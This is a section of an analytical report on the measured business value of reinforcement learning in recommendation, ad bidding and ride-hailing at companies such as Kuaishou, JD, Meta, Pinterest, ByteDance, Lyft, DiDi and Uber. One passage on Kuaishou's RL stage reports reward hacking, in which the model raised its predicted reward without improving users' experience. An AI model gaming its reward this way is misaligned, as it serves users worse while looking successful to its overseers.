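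Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, arguing that OneRec's RL stage aligns the generator with the ranking model and doesn't optimise long-term reward. Their system, built at the Russian internet company VK, plans over a whole music-listening session. It beat supervised methods in off-policy evaluation on a public dataset, but they report no live test.

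Kuaishou tested its model live with and without the RL stage. RL raised the time users spent in the main app by 0.26% and in Kuaishou Lite by 0.22%. Watch time rose by 0.21% and 0.71%, respectively. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in app time as statistically significant, so these gains are real, though small.

In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, OneRec with RL only matched the old recommender. App time rose by 0.01% on the main app and 0.06% on Lite, while likes and follows fell by 2% to 3%. When the reward model also picked the best of the generated videos before users saw them, app time rose by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Lite. Kuaishou doesn't show how much of that gain would remain without RL if it kept this final selection step.

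Another experiment suggests that the two steps partly do the same job. Using a simpler reward, the predicted chance of a view, Kuaishou varied how many videos the model generated for each request. RL improved app time by 0.49 percentage points with 32 videos, but by only 0.09 points with 512, the number used in production. A model without RL can make up for weaker guesses by generating more of them, so part of RL's value at Kuaishou may be that it could save computing power. Kuaishou says the whole system costs 10.6% as much to run as a conventional recommender, but credits that saving mainly to engineering and the new design.

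The RL stage also caused problems. At first it pushed the share of codes that matched a real video below 50%, until engineers added a second reward for valid codes. In another test, a change to the training method raised the predicted reward by 5.61% but app time by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed the gap to slight reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well on the reward without improving users' experience.

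The gains measured in money are much larger. In Kuaishou's local services business, OneRec raised gross merchandise value (GMV) by 21.01% and orders by 17.89%, and Kuaishou then moved all of that business's traffic to OneRec. *OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports GMV gains in Kuaishou's shopping recommendations of 14.7% for product listings, 10.3% for short videos and 4.9% for live streams. OneMall's RL stage also gets its reward from the existing ranking model.

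These figures combine the effects of the new model design, the new item codes and RL. The video tests can't separate those effects on sales, because they measured time spent, not purchases. Kuaishou has therefore shown that a recommender with an RL stage can sell a good deal more, but the live gains it attributes to RL alone are in engagement, and all are below 2%.

### JD's allocation of computing power

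JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, has published a revenue effect for RL itself. Its system, MaRCA, decides how much computing each advertising request gets and leaves the recommendation models unchanged. Each request passes through several stages that narrow down the possible ads, and a stage can do more work by, for example, searching more sources or passing on a longer list (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *MaRCA*). Extra work tends to find better ads, but JD has a fixed number of machines and traffic varies widely through the day.

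For each request, the system estimates the advertising revenue Q and the computing cost C of each combination of settings, and it picks the combination with the highest value of

$$Q - \lambda C$$

where λ (lambda) is the current price of computing power. Suppose a heavy search uses 10 units of computing and a light one uses 4, and λ is 0.1 cents per unit. For a frequent buyer, the heavy search should bring in 2.0 cents and the light one 1.2. After the computing cost, they are worth 1.0 and 0.8 cents, so the system runs the heavy search. For a casual visitor who would bring in 0.7 or 0.5 cents, the values are −0.3 and 0.1, so the light search wins. At a busy hour λ might double, and then even the frequent buyer gets the light search, at 0.4 cents against zero.

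MaRCA uses RL to estimate Q. It treats each stage as a separate learner and trains them together on the revenue from the whole request, because a poor early choice limits what later stages can do. In live use, each stage decides with local information. A controller forecasts the load and adjusts λ before traffic arrives. The learners plan over a single request, so the system doesn't account for whether the customer comes back later.

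JD compared five methods in a four-week A/B test:

| Method | RL | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules based on stress tests and experience | No | Baseline |
| DCAF, a published optimisation method | No | +3.67% |
| RL-MPCA, an earlier RL method with one learner | Yes | +12.16% |
| MaRCA with a controller that reacts to load | Yes | +14.93% |
| MaRCA with a controller that forecasts load | Yes | +16.67% |

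The last version earned about 12.5% more than DCAF, and this comparison is a better guide to the value of RL than the one with fixed rules. RL may not explain the whole gap, because DCAF also treats the stages as independent, and a supervised model that captured the links between them might narrow it. The forecasting controller, which isn't RL, accounts for about 1.5% of revenue.

This is the strongest result in this section because the test measured the platform's own revenue, lasted four weeks, and included a non-RL method in the comparison. The gain required no extra computing power, so much of the additional revenue should become profit. After the test, JD moved all its traffic to MaRCA, which now handles hundreds of billions of requests a day.

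The main doubt is interference. All the groups draw on the same advertisers' budgets, so part of the 16.67% could be spending that moved from one group to another. Jiang and colleagues don't describe splitting the budgets to prevent this. They report that advertisers' sales per unit of spending rose by 1.29%, plus or minus 3.96 points, so there is no clear sign that the extra spending was a worse deal for advertisers.

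### Is watch time a good stand-in for revenue?

YouTube and Kuaishou measured attention in their video feeds, assuming that it leads to income. That link depends on how the app makes money. In Kuaishou's tests, two measures of attention moved in opposite directions. With 32 generated videos per request and predicted viewing as the reward, adding RL raised watch time from 1.62% to 3.17% above the old system, but lowered the number of videos viewed from 4.18% to 9.87% below it.

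If an app showed one ad after every ten videos, the RL version would show about 6% fewer ads than the version without RL, even though people watched for longer. If the app instead placed ads by minutes watched, the RL version would show about 1.5% more, so the same test could count as a loss or a gain. Kuaishou's engineers warned that the longer watch time didn't prove the recommendations were good. With the reward that combined several reactions, both watch time and the number of videos viewed rose.

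YouTube's results show a milder version of the same conflict. The top-K multiplier raised watch time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%, and the importance ratio raised videos viewed without a significant change in watch time. Chen and colleagues took both as signs that users were better off, but neither result is strong evidence of a change in advertising income without knowing how YouTube placed its ads.

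Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, is probably more closely tied to long-run revenue than watch time is, because users who leave bring in nothing. Kuaishou measures it by seven-day lifetime. In the test of the full OneRec system, app time rose by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Lite, while seven-day lifetime rose by only 0.05% and 0.08%. Both retention gains exceed the 0.01% that Kuaishou regards as significant, but assuming that retention rises as fast as app time would have overestimated them more than tenfold.

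A week is also short for judging retention. Neither Kuaishou's one-week test nor YouTube's reward, which covers at most the next 10 hours, could detect a reversal as slow as the one that followed Facebook's ranking change.

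## Has it made advertising more profitable?

Tests in advertising measure financial value more directly than tests on video feeds, because every ad has a price and an advertiser who expects something in return. The best-supported gain, from Meta, is 0.17%. Alibaba, Kuaishou and ByteDance report gains of 8% or more, but their tests can't show how much of that money was new rather than moved from elsewhere.

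### One campaign, thousands of auctions

To set up a campaign, an advertiser gives the platform an ad, a budget, an end date and a goal such as purchases. Whenever a user opens a page, the platform runs an auction among the ads that could fill the space. A campaign may be eligible for hundreds or thousands of auctions a minute, so the platform's software bids for the advertiser.

This software usually combines a supervised model that predicts the chance that a particular user will buy with a controller that sets one bid level for the whole campaign. The bid in each auction is the bid level times the predicted chance. With a level of €20, the campaign bids €0.20 for a user with a 1% chance of buying and €0.60 for a user with a 3% chance.

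The controller has to make the budget last. If the level is too high, the money runs out by noon and the campaign misses the evening's customers. If it is too low, part of the budget goes unspent. A common design adjusts the level at each step:

$$\text{new level} = \text{old level} + K_p \times \text{current lag} + K_i \times \text{sum of all lags so far}$$

The lag is how far spending is behind schedule. The sum makes the controller raise the level more when a lag persists. Engineers choose K_p and K_i, which set how strongly the controller reacts to the current lag and to the sum, respectively. Suppose half of the day's opportunities have passed and the campaign has spent 40% of its budget, so the current lag is 0.10. If all the lags so far add up to 0.50, then with K_p = 10 and K_i = 1 the level rises by €1.00 + €0.50, from €20 to €21.50.

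Bidding on ads from a fixed budget is a sequential problem because money spent now isn't available later. RL could replace the controller that sets the bids, but a neural network's mistakes are hard to explain to the advertisers whose money it spends. Meta and Pinterest therefore use RL to tune their existing controllers.

### Meta's tuned controller

Meta sets each campaign's bid level once a minute using a formula with a couple of dozen parameters. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) kept the formula and used RL to find better values for its parameters (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*).

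The old controller always bid the same way in the same situation, so Meta couldn't learn from its logs what a higher or lower bid would have earned. Meta therefore multiplied each bid level by a random factor on a small share of traffic for two weeks. The factor was usually between 0.9 and 1.1 and never outside 0.5 to 1.5. The random changes lowered performance by about 0.5% on the affected traffic, which was close to the most the company would accept. The test produced logs of about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions.

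That loss is small compared with a lasting gain. If the noise covered 5% of traffic, two weeks of it would have lost 0.05% of one week's total performance, and a 0.17% improvement on all traffic would have made that up in about two days. Even if the noise had covered all traffic for those two weeks, the improvement would have made up the loss in six weeks.

Meta trained the bidder entirely offline, because at its scale a slightly worse bidder can lose millions of dollars within hours. A neural network learned to estimate the total value a campaign would collect after a given bid. The discount factor was 0.9998 per minute, so a sale one day later counted about 75% as much as an immediate one.

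A network trained on logs may overestimate the value of actions that aren't in them. Nearly all the logged bids were within 15% of the old controller's choice, so the estimate for a bid 40% higher is close to a guess. Meta used conservative Q-learning, which adds a training penalty that lowers the estimated value of bids across the whole ±50% range, mostly where the estimates are highest, and raises it for bids like those in the logs.

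The team chose the size of the penalty in a simulator. With little or no penalty, performance swung abruptly during training. With a weight of 1.0, the bidder barely differed from the old controller. With a weight of 0.1, the bidder improved steadily and stayed more than 0.5% above the old controller. Meta then discarded the neural networks and deployed only the tuned parameters, so the live bidder costs no more to run and is no harder to explain than before.

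Meta ran two A/B tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion impressions. In the first, the tuned controller raised the main performance metric by 0.17%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.30%. In the second, run after launch, the tuned controller beat the old one by 0.16%, which makes it unlikely that the first result was due to chance.

The metric is a proxy for the total value of the impressions that advertisers won. Revenue also rose significantly in both tests, but Korenkevych and colleagues don't publish by how much. If revenue rose as much as the metric, a platform with €10 billion in yearly ad sales would gain about €17 million a year, with an interval of €5 million to €30 million.

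Rawat attributes the small gain to the strength of the old controller. Korenkevych and colleagues add that their own precautions limited it, since RL could only tune the old formula's settings and had to stay close to the logged bids.

### What happens when every advertiser has a learner?

Meta's training treated rival campaigns as part of the environment, while Alibaba tested what happens when the rivals learn too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) describes Alibaba's system, which bids for ads that appear beside product searches. The older method set one bid per keyword. The new one calculates each bid by multiplying the predicted chance of a purchase by a level that an RL policy resets every hour, with one learner for each ad.

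The hourly step was adopted after a learner that made decisions auction by auction failed to generalise. That learner beat keyword bidding by 250% on the day it trained on but did 10% worse than keyword bidding on another day, because it had memorised one day's random sequence of shoppers. Hourly totals vary much less from day to day, and the hourly learner's simulated gain fell only from 120% on its training day to 99% on another.

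Alibaba couldn't afford random bids in live auctions, so its learning algorithms explored in a simulator built from complete auction logs. This avoided the exploration cost that Meta paid, but the simulator overestimated the gain. For ten ads with no keywords in common, it predicted 98.74% more purchases per unit of cost, while the live gain was 35.04%. Live results for individual ads ranged from −9.79% to +65.19%. Their simple mean is 29.3%, so the published 35.04% is probably a weighted average, perhaps by spending.

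Alibaba then ran the same method on 1,000 large ads that competed with one another, in a live test on 5 February 2018:

| Method, compared with keyword bidding | Purchases per unit of cost | Conversion rate | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner rewarded for its own ad's purchases | +6.29% | +3.12% | −3.36% |
| Each learner also rewarded for all ads' purchases | +13.01% | +12.62% | −0.74% |

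Competition may not fully explain the drop from 35.04% to 6.29%, because the two tests used different ads. In the more reliable comparison within the table, a shared reward doubled the gain.

Rawat's explanation is that separate learners bid up one another's costs. The last column doesn't fit this explanation well, since the cost per click fell with both methods, and fell more with separate learners. Most of the difference was in the conversion rate, which suggests that the separate learners were showing ads to the wrong shoppers.

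A hypothetical search for running shoes shows how that can happen. Ad A has a 4% chance of a sale and a bid level of €20, so it bids €0.80. Ad B has a 2% chance, but its learner has budget left and has raised its level to €45, so it bids €0.90 and wins. B's learner is rewarded if B makes a sale, and its reward doesn't fall for the likelier sale it displaced. With a shared reward, the displaced sale lowers B's reward too, so its learner lowers its bid level.

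B's advertiser is paying for a bidder that now sometimes lets a rival win. Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba published only averages for the 1,000 ads, so it isn't clear how many advertisers did worse than they would have with a bidder that worked only for them. The test also lasted only one day.

### Daily settings at Pinterest, two-minute choices at Kuaishou

Pinterest tunes its auto-bidding controller separately for each campaign. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes the tuning system, RLBP. Once a day, RLBP lowers, keeps or raises each of two settings, K_p and K_i, which gives it nine combinations to choose from. The ordinary controller then runs with those settings for 24 hours. The deployed version of RLBP is a contextual bandit because its discount factor is zero.

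For each combination, a neural network predicts the change in the share of budget spent and the change in cost per click. The system combines the two predictions with a weight β (beta) that shrinks in the campaign's last week:

$$\text{score} = \text{change in budget use} - \beta \times \text{change in cost per click}$$

Suppose a stronger setting would raise budget use by 1% and cost per click by 0.8%, while a gentler one would lower them by 0.2% and 0.5%. Each setting's score is the change in budget use minus β times the change in cost per click. Early in the campaign, when β is 1, the gentler setting scores higher, at 0.3 against 0.2. Near the deadline, when β is 0.2, the stronger setting scores higher, at 0.84 against −0.1. The system therefore plans for the deadline by following a rule that engineers wrote, not by learning about delayed rewards.

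Pinterest keeps exploring after launch. To limit the damage, it reserves part of each campaign's budget and a separate group of users for random choices among the nine combinations.

In a seven-day A/B test, RLBP cut cost per click by a statistically significant 0.25%, while revenue was flat. Among campaigns that ended during the test, revenue rose by 0.43% and cost per click by 0.18%, which fits the intended push to spend before the deadline. After launch, Pinterest kept a small share of traffic on the old settings for two months. Cost per click was 0.98% lower under RLBP for campaigns with at least a week left and 0.72% lower for the rest. Zhou and colleagues ran no significance test on these figures because the holdout was small, and treat the A/B test as the better estimate.

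Kuaishou, the company behind OneRec, gives more of the work to learned components. In the system described in *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews each campaign every hour and sets limits such as the highest and lowest allowed bid. Every two minutes, an RL agent picks one of five to ten ready-made bidders, which bids within those limits. The agent learns from live results, but it can only choose among bidders that engineers have already checked, so its worst possible mistake is picking the wrong one.

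Kuaishou compared HOBA with a system it had refined for more than three years. The main test ran from 8 to 14 December 2025 on 20% of ads, which came to 4,982 campaigns with a budget of $8.7 million:

| Measure | Old system | HOBA |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns within the advertiser's target cost, weighted by spending | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Share of budget spent | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| Value of conversions | $18.5m | $20.0m |
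| Value per dollar spent | $2.15 | $2.22 |

The value of conversions rose by 8.1%. Roughly half of the increase came from spending more of the budgets, and the rest came mostly from getting more value for each dollar. The figures don't fit together exactly, because $20.0 million in conversion value at $2.22 per dollar spent implies about $9.0 million of spending, which is more than the stated budget.

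The test also can't isolate RL's contribution, because it introduced the language model, the RL agent and the pool of bidders together. On a simulated auction benchmark, removing the RL agent lowered the score by 10.7% and removing the language model lowered it by 7.1%. The old system already used a bidder trained on logs, so the live test compared two learned systems. Wu and colleagues report a similar gain in value per dollar, 3.5%, after the launch to all campaigns, but by then there was no control group.

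### Paying users to watch ads

Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app in China, offers some users a small payment if they watch an ad to the end. The platform has to set the amount before it knows what the ad will earn, because advertisers bid for the slot only after the user accepts. If the user declines, the session ends. Sessions last about an hour and are capped at 6 to 20 offers.

An invented example shows why this is a sequential problem. An ad earns 8 cents on average. Users accept an offer of 2 cents 40% of the time and an offer of 4 cents 55% of the time, and everyone who accepts finishes the ad. Counting only this ad, the lower offer earns 0.40 × (8 − 2) = 2.4 cents and the higher one 0.55 × (8 − 4) = 2.2 cents. But if each accepted offer also keeps the session going, and that is worth another 3 cents, the lower offer is worth 0.40 × 9 = 3.6 cents and the higher one 0.55 × 7 = 3.85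 cents, so the platform should make the higher offer.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report four A/B tests run one after another. Each group had more than 10 million users, and the total paid to users didn't differ significantly between groups. Net profit here means ad revenue minus those payments:

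| Test | New policy | Compared with | Net profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | TD3+BC, an offline RL method that stays close to the logged offers | A causal model that considers one offer at a time | +7.72% |
| March–April | IQL, an offline RL method that learns values only from logged offers | TD3+BC | −0.92%, not significant |
| May–June | IQL plus a learned model of user behaviour | TD3+BC | +7.96% |
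| June | IQL without the user model | IQL with the user model | −6.56% |

ByteDance launched the first and third policies. It rejected plain IQL after the second test, although an offline scorer trained on logged data had given IQL a slightly higher score than TD3+BC on one large dataset. The model of user behaviour predicts whether a user will accept an offer and finish the ad, and how much the ad will earn. It is used to generate extra training examples for offers that are rare in the logs. These examples cover only one step ahead because the model's errors grow quickly over longer sequences.

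The June test is unusual because few companies publish an experiment that removes a component they have already launched. Plain IQL showed users 23.68% more ads but earned 4.77% less revenue, probably because it spread the payments over many users whom advertisers valued less. A team that judged it by the number of ads shown would have called it a success.

The March test also gives some evidence on whether planning ahead helps, because the older policy considered only one offer at a time. On another version of the app, TD3+BC beat a bandit by 10.23%. But both comparisons changed more than the planning horizon. When the researchers changed only the discount factor, in offline evaluation, planning ahead raised the estimated gain from 9.4% to 11.2% for TD3+BC and from 12.6% to 15.0% for IQL. This suggests that planning accounts for about two percentage points of the gain and other improvements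 account for the rest.

These are strong results for the platform because they measure money directly, with equal payments to users. They leave out the costs of computing, staff and exploration, which randomly changed the amounts offered to real users by up to 50%. The number of users who kept using the app didn't change significantly over 30 days.

### Who gains, and is the spending new?

At Pinterest, advertisers got clicks 0.25% cheaper, and Pinterest's revenue stayed the same. If that saving applied to all of Pinterest's 2025 advertising revenue of $4.2 billion, advertisers would get about $10 million a year in extra clicks. Pinterest would benefit only if advertisers later raised their budgets.

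At Kuaishou, both sides appear to have gained, since advertisers got more value per dollar and the company collected more of their budgets. But better pacing can raise a platform's revenue only until campaigns spend their full budgets, and further growth requires larger budgets. If campaigns already spend 94.2% of their budgets, spending the rest would raise revenue by 6.2%, and HOBA achieved more than half of that increase.

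ByteDance's ad revenue rose by 6.80% in the May–June test while the number of ads shown barely changed, so advertisers paid about 7% more per ad. That may have been a fair price if the policy found users who were more likely to buy, but the effect on advertisers is unknown because Zhao and colleagues at ByteDance measured neither sales nor advertisers' returns.

It is harder to tell whether the extra spending was new. As in JD's test, ByteDance's groups drew on the same advertisers' budgets, so some of the extra revenue may have moved from one group to the other. Kuaishou put 20% of ads on the new system, where they still competed with the other 80%, so a sale that a HOBA campaign took from a rival would also count as a gain.

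Splitting each advertiser's budget between the two systems would stop money from moving between groups. Pinterest separates budgets and users this way for its random exploration, but neither Kuaishou nor ByteDance describes doing so for its main comparison. A split would still miss the slowest effect, whether advertisers who get better results spend more the next quarter. Pinterest's two-month holdout was long enough to start looking for that effect, but it measured the share of each budget that campaigns spent, not whether the budgets grew.

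## Has it earned money in ride-hailing?

Lyft estimates that an RL system for matching drivers to riders adds more than $30 million a year to its revenue, a little under 1% of its 2021 total. Uber and the Chinese company DiDi instead report gains in drivers' income, mostly between 0.5% and 2%. Because riders compete for the same drivers, the companies rely mainly on switchback tests.

The case for planning ahead is also clearer in ride-hailing than in recommendation or advertising, because every trip changes what the driver can earn next. The old systems at Lyft and DiDi largely ignored this effect.

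### Why the nearest driver can be the wrong choice

A ride-hailing platform collects requests for a few seconds, then matches them to free drivers as a batch. The software gives every possible driver–rider pair a weight for how good the match would be. It then finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight, using each driver and each rider at most once. DiDi does this every two seconds.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), which describes Lyft's system, gives an example of how waiting to assign drivers can shorten pick-ups. Rider 1 requests a trip when driver B is two minutes away and driver A is three minutes away. A minute later, rider 2 requests a trip, five minutes from B and ten from A. If the platform has already sent B to rider 1, the two pick-ups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. If it had waited for both requests, it would have sent A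 to rider 1 and B to rider 2, which takes 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

The mistake does the most harm when drivers are scarce. The nearest free driver may then be far away, and drivers can't carry paying passengers during a long pick-up. This leaves even fewer drivers free for the next request. Economists call this spiral a wild goose chase.

Batching fixes the first problem but still ignores future trips if the weights count only pick-up time or fare. Two trips with the same fare can leave one driver outside a busy station and the other in a suburb with no passengers.

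### Putting a price on the destination

RL learns a value function, which estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Suppose two drivers start work in Oakland at 7 am, and one earns $300 before logging off while the other earns $150. The estimated value of being in Oakland at 7 am is then their average, $225.

Lyft uses these values to set the weight of each match:

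$$w = r + (1-p)\,[\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here r is the expected fare after allowing for cancellations, p is the chance of cancellation and d is the length of the trip. V(s) is the value of the driver's current position and V(s′) is the value of the destination, so the bracket measures how the trip changes the driver's prospects.

An invented example shows how this changes a match. Drivers A and B are waiting in a district where a driver can expect to earn another €30. Rider 1 will pay €20 to go to a quiet suburb, where a driver can expect to earn €15. Rider 2 will pay €15 to go to a busy station, where a driver can expect to earn €35. Driver A is close to both riders, so either trip has a 90% chance of going ahead with A. Driver B is farther away, so the chance is 60%. A driver whose rider cancels stays in the district. The example ignores discounting.

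A system that counts only fares sends A, the more reliable driver, to rider 1, who has the higher fare. With the value term, rider 1's trip is worth 20 + 15 − 30 = €5 and rider 2's is worth 15 + 35 − 30 = €20. Sending A to rider 2 then gives a total weight of 0.9 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = €21, compared with 0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = €16.50 for sending A to rider 1.

| Match | Expected fares now | Expected later earnings | Total |
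|---|---|---|---|
| A to rider 1, B to rider 2 | €27.00 | €49.50 | €76.50 |
| A to rider 2, B to rider 1 | €25.50 | €55.50 | €81.00 |

The drivers together give up €1.50 in fares and gain €6 later.

The result depends on the difference in cancellation risk. If both trips were certain to happen, either match would produce €85, because the same two trips would take place. The value term would then matter only when there were too few drivers. With one free driver, for example, rider 1's trip would lead to €35 in total and rider 2's to €50, so the system would serve rider 2 even though rider 1's fare is higher.

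Lyft keeps the values current with the one-step update described at the start of the report, using the fare as the reward. An idle driver counts as having made a four-second trip that paid nothing, so values fall in places where drivers sit waiting. To cover places with little data, Lyft builds each value from shared factors, such as nearby map squares, the time of day and the type of vehicle. Its engineers rejected a neural network as too opaque for such a critical system.

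### DiDi's 1.3% and its 5.3%

DiDi's earlier system did use a neural network. It learned values from historical trips and did not update them while matching. *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports significant gains in driver income and user experience from large live tests. Rawat puts the gains at about 0.5% to 2%. According to *Increasing ride-share efficiency*, an announcement from INFORMS, the system was used in 20 Chinese cities and improved driver income and the share of requests fulfilled by up to 2%. INFORMS is the operations research society that gave DiDi a prize for the work in 2019.

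*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the next version, which learned online. It replaced the network with a table that holds one value for each map cell and is updated every 10 seconds. DiDi's infrastructure couldn't report the outcome of each match fast enough, so the update averages over the two possible outcomes, weighted by the predicted probability that the trip will be completed.

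The match weight combines the fare, the change in value and a penalty for problems such as long pick-ups. The value table starts empty, so the fare gets more weight early in the day. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 in the morning to 0.008 at night, when nearly all the rest was on the change in value. In another city, it fell from 0.76 to 0.19.

DiDi tested a limited version for two weeks in five cities outside China, switching every three hours between it and the company's standard short-sighted matching:

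| City | Requests | Driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.5 million | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.1 million | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.0 million | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.5 million | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.2 million | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average, weighted by requests | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

The first two cities accounted for 86% of the requests and most of the gain. The simple average gain across the five cities is only 0.58%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that short-sighted matching already works well in small cities, where sparse drivers and riders leave few alternatives. They publish no confidence intervals, so the loss in City V could be noise.

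In late December 2021, DiDi moved one major city entirely to the new system. It estimated a gain of about 5.3%, using synthetic difference-in-differences on data from 37 cities.

The 5.3% can't replace the 1.34%, because it can't be converted to income. DiDi blended several performance measures into one and anonymised the combined measure. The 5.3% also comes from a single city, without random assignment, over a short period that began around the holidays. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal changes may have contributed to the result.

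They also argue that switchbacks understate long-term effects, and Lyft's experience supports this. Lyft found that most of its measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, because the system can move drivers towards a busy area only when passengers are going there. If DiDi's cities adjust as slowly, they are still adjusting for most of a three-hour window. The 1.34% is therefore the better estimate of the income gain, and it may be somewhat low.

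### Lyft's $30 million

Lyft started its project in early 2020, when the pandemic cut demand and then left the company short of drivers. In 2021 it tested the system for a month in all its regions, using windows of more than four hours. Lyft randomly assigned one window in each neighbouring pair to the new system and the other to the old one. It swapped the assignments the following week so that both systems ran at the same hours of the week, and it discarded the data from around each switch.

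The share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%. If 4% of requests had previously gone unfilled, that would mean about one extra match for every 200 requests. Riders cancelled 3% fewer requests, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Azagirre and colleagues estimate that the system adds millions of rides and more than $30 million in revenue a year. Lyft launched the system in all its regions in late 2021.

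Lyft's total revenue in 2021 was $3.2 billion, so the gain is about 0.9%. That is close to DiDi's result, although DiDi's figure is for drivers' income rather than company revenue.

Lyft has to pay for insurance and payment processing on every extra ride. If half the gain remained after those costs, Lyft would keep $15 million a year. The paper has 18 authors. Even if they had all worked on nothing else for two years at $400,000 a year each, the project would have cost about $14 million, which one year's remaining gain would roughly cover. The system also needed no extra spending on incentives for drivers to relocate.

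The $30 million is less certain than the percentages because it comes from Lyft's internal models, and Azagirre and colleagues don't explain the calculation. The test also took place during a shortage of drivers, when better matching is worth most, so the gain may be smaller when drivers are plentiful.

The winner's curse may also have inflated the estimate, since a version chosen for its test results may have done well partly by chance. Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), an article from Northwestern University's business school, describes more than a year of testing revised versions until one beat the old system on every important measure. A month of data from every region limits this bias.

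Sébastien Martin, who co-wrote the Lyft paper, told Kellogg Insight that the system also makes other teams' work harder. A team testing new prices, for example, wants everything else to stay constant, but the matching algorithm keeps changing on its own. The revenue estimate does not account for this added difficulty.

### Uber adds a value signal in 400 cities

Uber described its system in a July 2025 engineering post, *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*. The system is closer to DiDi's first design than to Lyft's. A neural network learns values from records of completed trips and idle periods, and engineers retrain it every week. Idle periods have a reward of zero, which lowers the value of destinations where drivers tend to sit idle.

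The matching software ranks partly by the learned value. Uber regularly compares the network's predictions with what drivers went on to earn on average from the same places and times. If the predictions get worse, the software automatically gives them less weight, which lets Uber run the system in more than 400 cities without adjusting it by hand for each one.

In Uber's switchback tests around the world, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber gives no margin of error, test length or revenue figure. It has since used the same values to position driverless cars on its platform, but has not published a measured gain from doing so.

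The three companies' results aren't fully independent. Zhiwei Qin, for instance, worked on both DiDi's and Lyft's systems, and Uber cites DiDi's 2022 paper. But each company tested the idea in its own market against the system it was already using, which makes a shared error less likely.

### What changed in 2026

DiDi's newest RL systems decide when to offer a match, which is separate from choosing the driver. Waiting a few seconds gives a better match time to appear, but it wastes the driver's and rider's time if the current match is already good. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) uses a contextual bandit to sort each driver–rider pair into a tier. A separate calculation turns the tiers into waiting times, with a limit on how often the system may delay matches that would have ended in a completed trip. The reward is 1 for a completed trip and negative for a cancellation, with adjustments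 that discourage needless delays.

Two months later, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN-HOLD*, replaced that hand-written reward with a learned one. A model learns to score how promising a match is by comparing completed matches with failed ones that involved the same rider, driver or local market. DiDi uses the score to train the bandit in a simulator.

A third system, GenMatch (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), moves away from RL. It takes in the whole batch and generates the list of matches one pair at a time. It is trained with supervised learning on matches that led to completed trips.

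DiDi ran live switchback tests of all three outside China:

| System | Compared with | Days | Share of requests completed | Driver income | Rider cancellations after a driver accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXHOLD | Prediction models with hand-set thresholds | 21 | +0.49% | +0.50% | −1.99% |
| ALIGN-HOLD | EXHOLD | 28 | +0.57% | +0.64% | −2.07% |
| GenMatch | DiDi's production matching | 14 | +3.86% | +2.99% | −7.61% |

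If the first two gains can be added together, drivers in the Brazilian cities where DiDi tested the systems earn about 1.1% more than under the old thresholds. DiDi fully deployed both systems in Brazil. Both are bandits, so their success doesn't show that planning ahead is worthwhile.

The gains depended heavily on the reward. When DiDi removed the adjustments from EXHOLD's reward in a live test, driver income fell by 1.85% instead of rising by 0.50%. A simple rule that delayed only the worst matches, by 10 seconds, cut income by 2.38%. For ALIGN-HOLD, the engineers filter out cases whose outcomes are a poor measure of match quality, such as a rider who cancels a short, convenient trip. Without the filter, completed trips still rose by 0.17%, but driver income fell by 0.37%. A company that deploys such a system without live tests could lose several times what a good version earns.

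GenMatch challenges the earlier results more directly. When its developers replayed logs from three cities, the 2022 RL system produced 0.02% to 0.27% less gross merchandise value than DiDi's 2026 production matching. The RL system had outperformed the 2021 production matching, but DiDi has improved its matching since then.

The replays are weak evidence, though. In the one city where DiDi ran both kinds of test, the replay predicted that GenMatch would raise GMV by 0.55%, and the live gain was 4.89%. An error that large could easily reverse a gap of 0.27%. GenMatch also keeps the idea behind the value function, since it takes an estimate of future value as an input. Still, the larger live gain shows that RL isn't the only way to improve matching, and that supervised models might have earned part of what the RL systems did.

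### What drivers and riders got

For a driver earning €1,000 a week, Uber's gain would be worth €5.20 and DiDi's 2022 gain €13.40. Lyft reports more earning opportunities for drivers but gives no number, and Martin says the extra income came from using drivers' time better, not from attracting more riders.

These gains are totals or averages, so they don't show whether some drivers earned less. The gains could also fade if higher earnings attract more drivers, because the same rides would be split among more people. A test that switches systems every few hours can't detect that.

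Riders benefited mostly from fewer cancellations and unfilled requests. Azagirre and colleagues also mention shorter waits and lower prices, but publish no figures for either. Some riders may not benefit, because a value-weighted system favours trips to places where drivers can earn more. In the worked example, the rider going to the suburb got the more distant driver despite offering the higher fare.

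Drivers' and riders' interests can also diverge across a whole city. In DiDi's City VI, driver income rose by 0.15% while the share of requests that ended in a completed trip fell by 1.10%. The sample was small, but a company tracking only income would have counted the city as a success.

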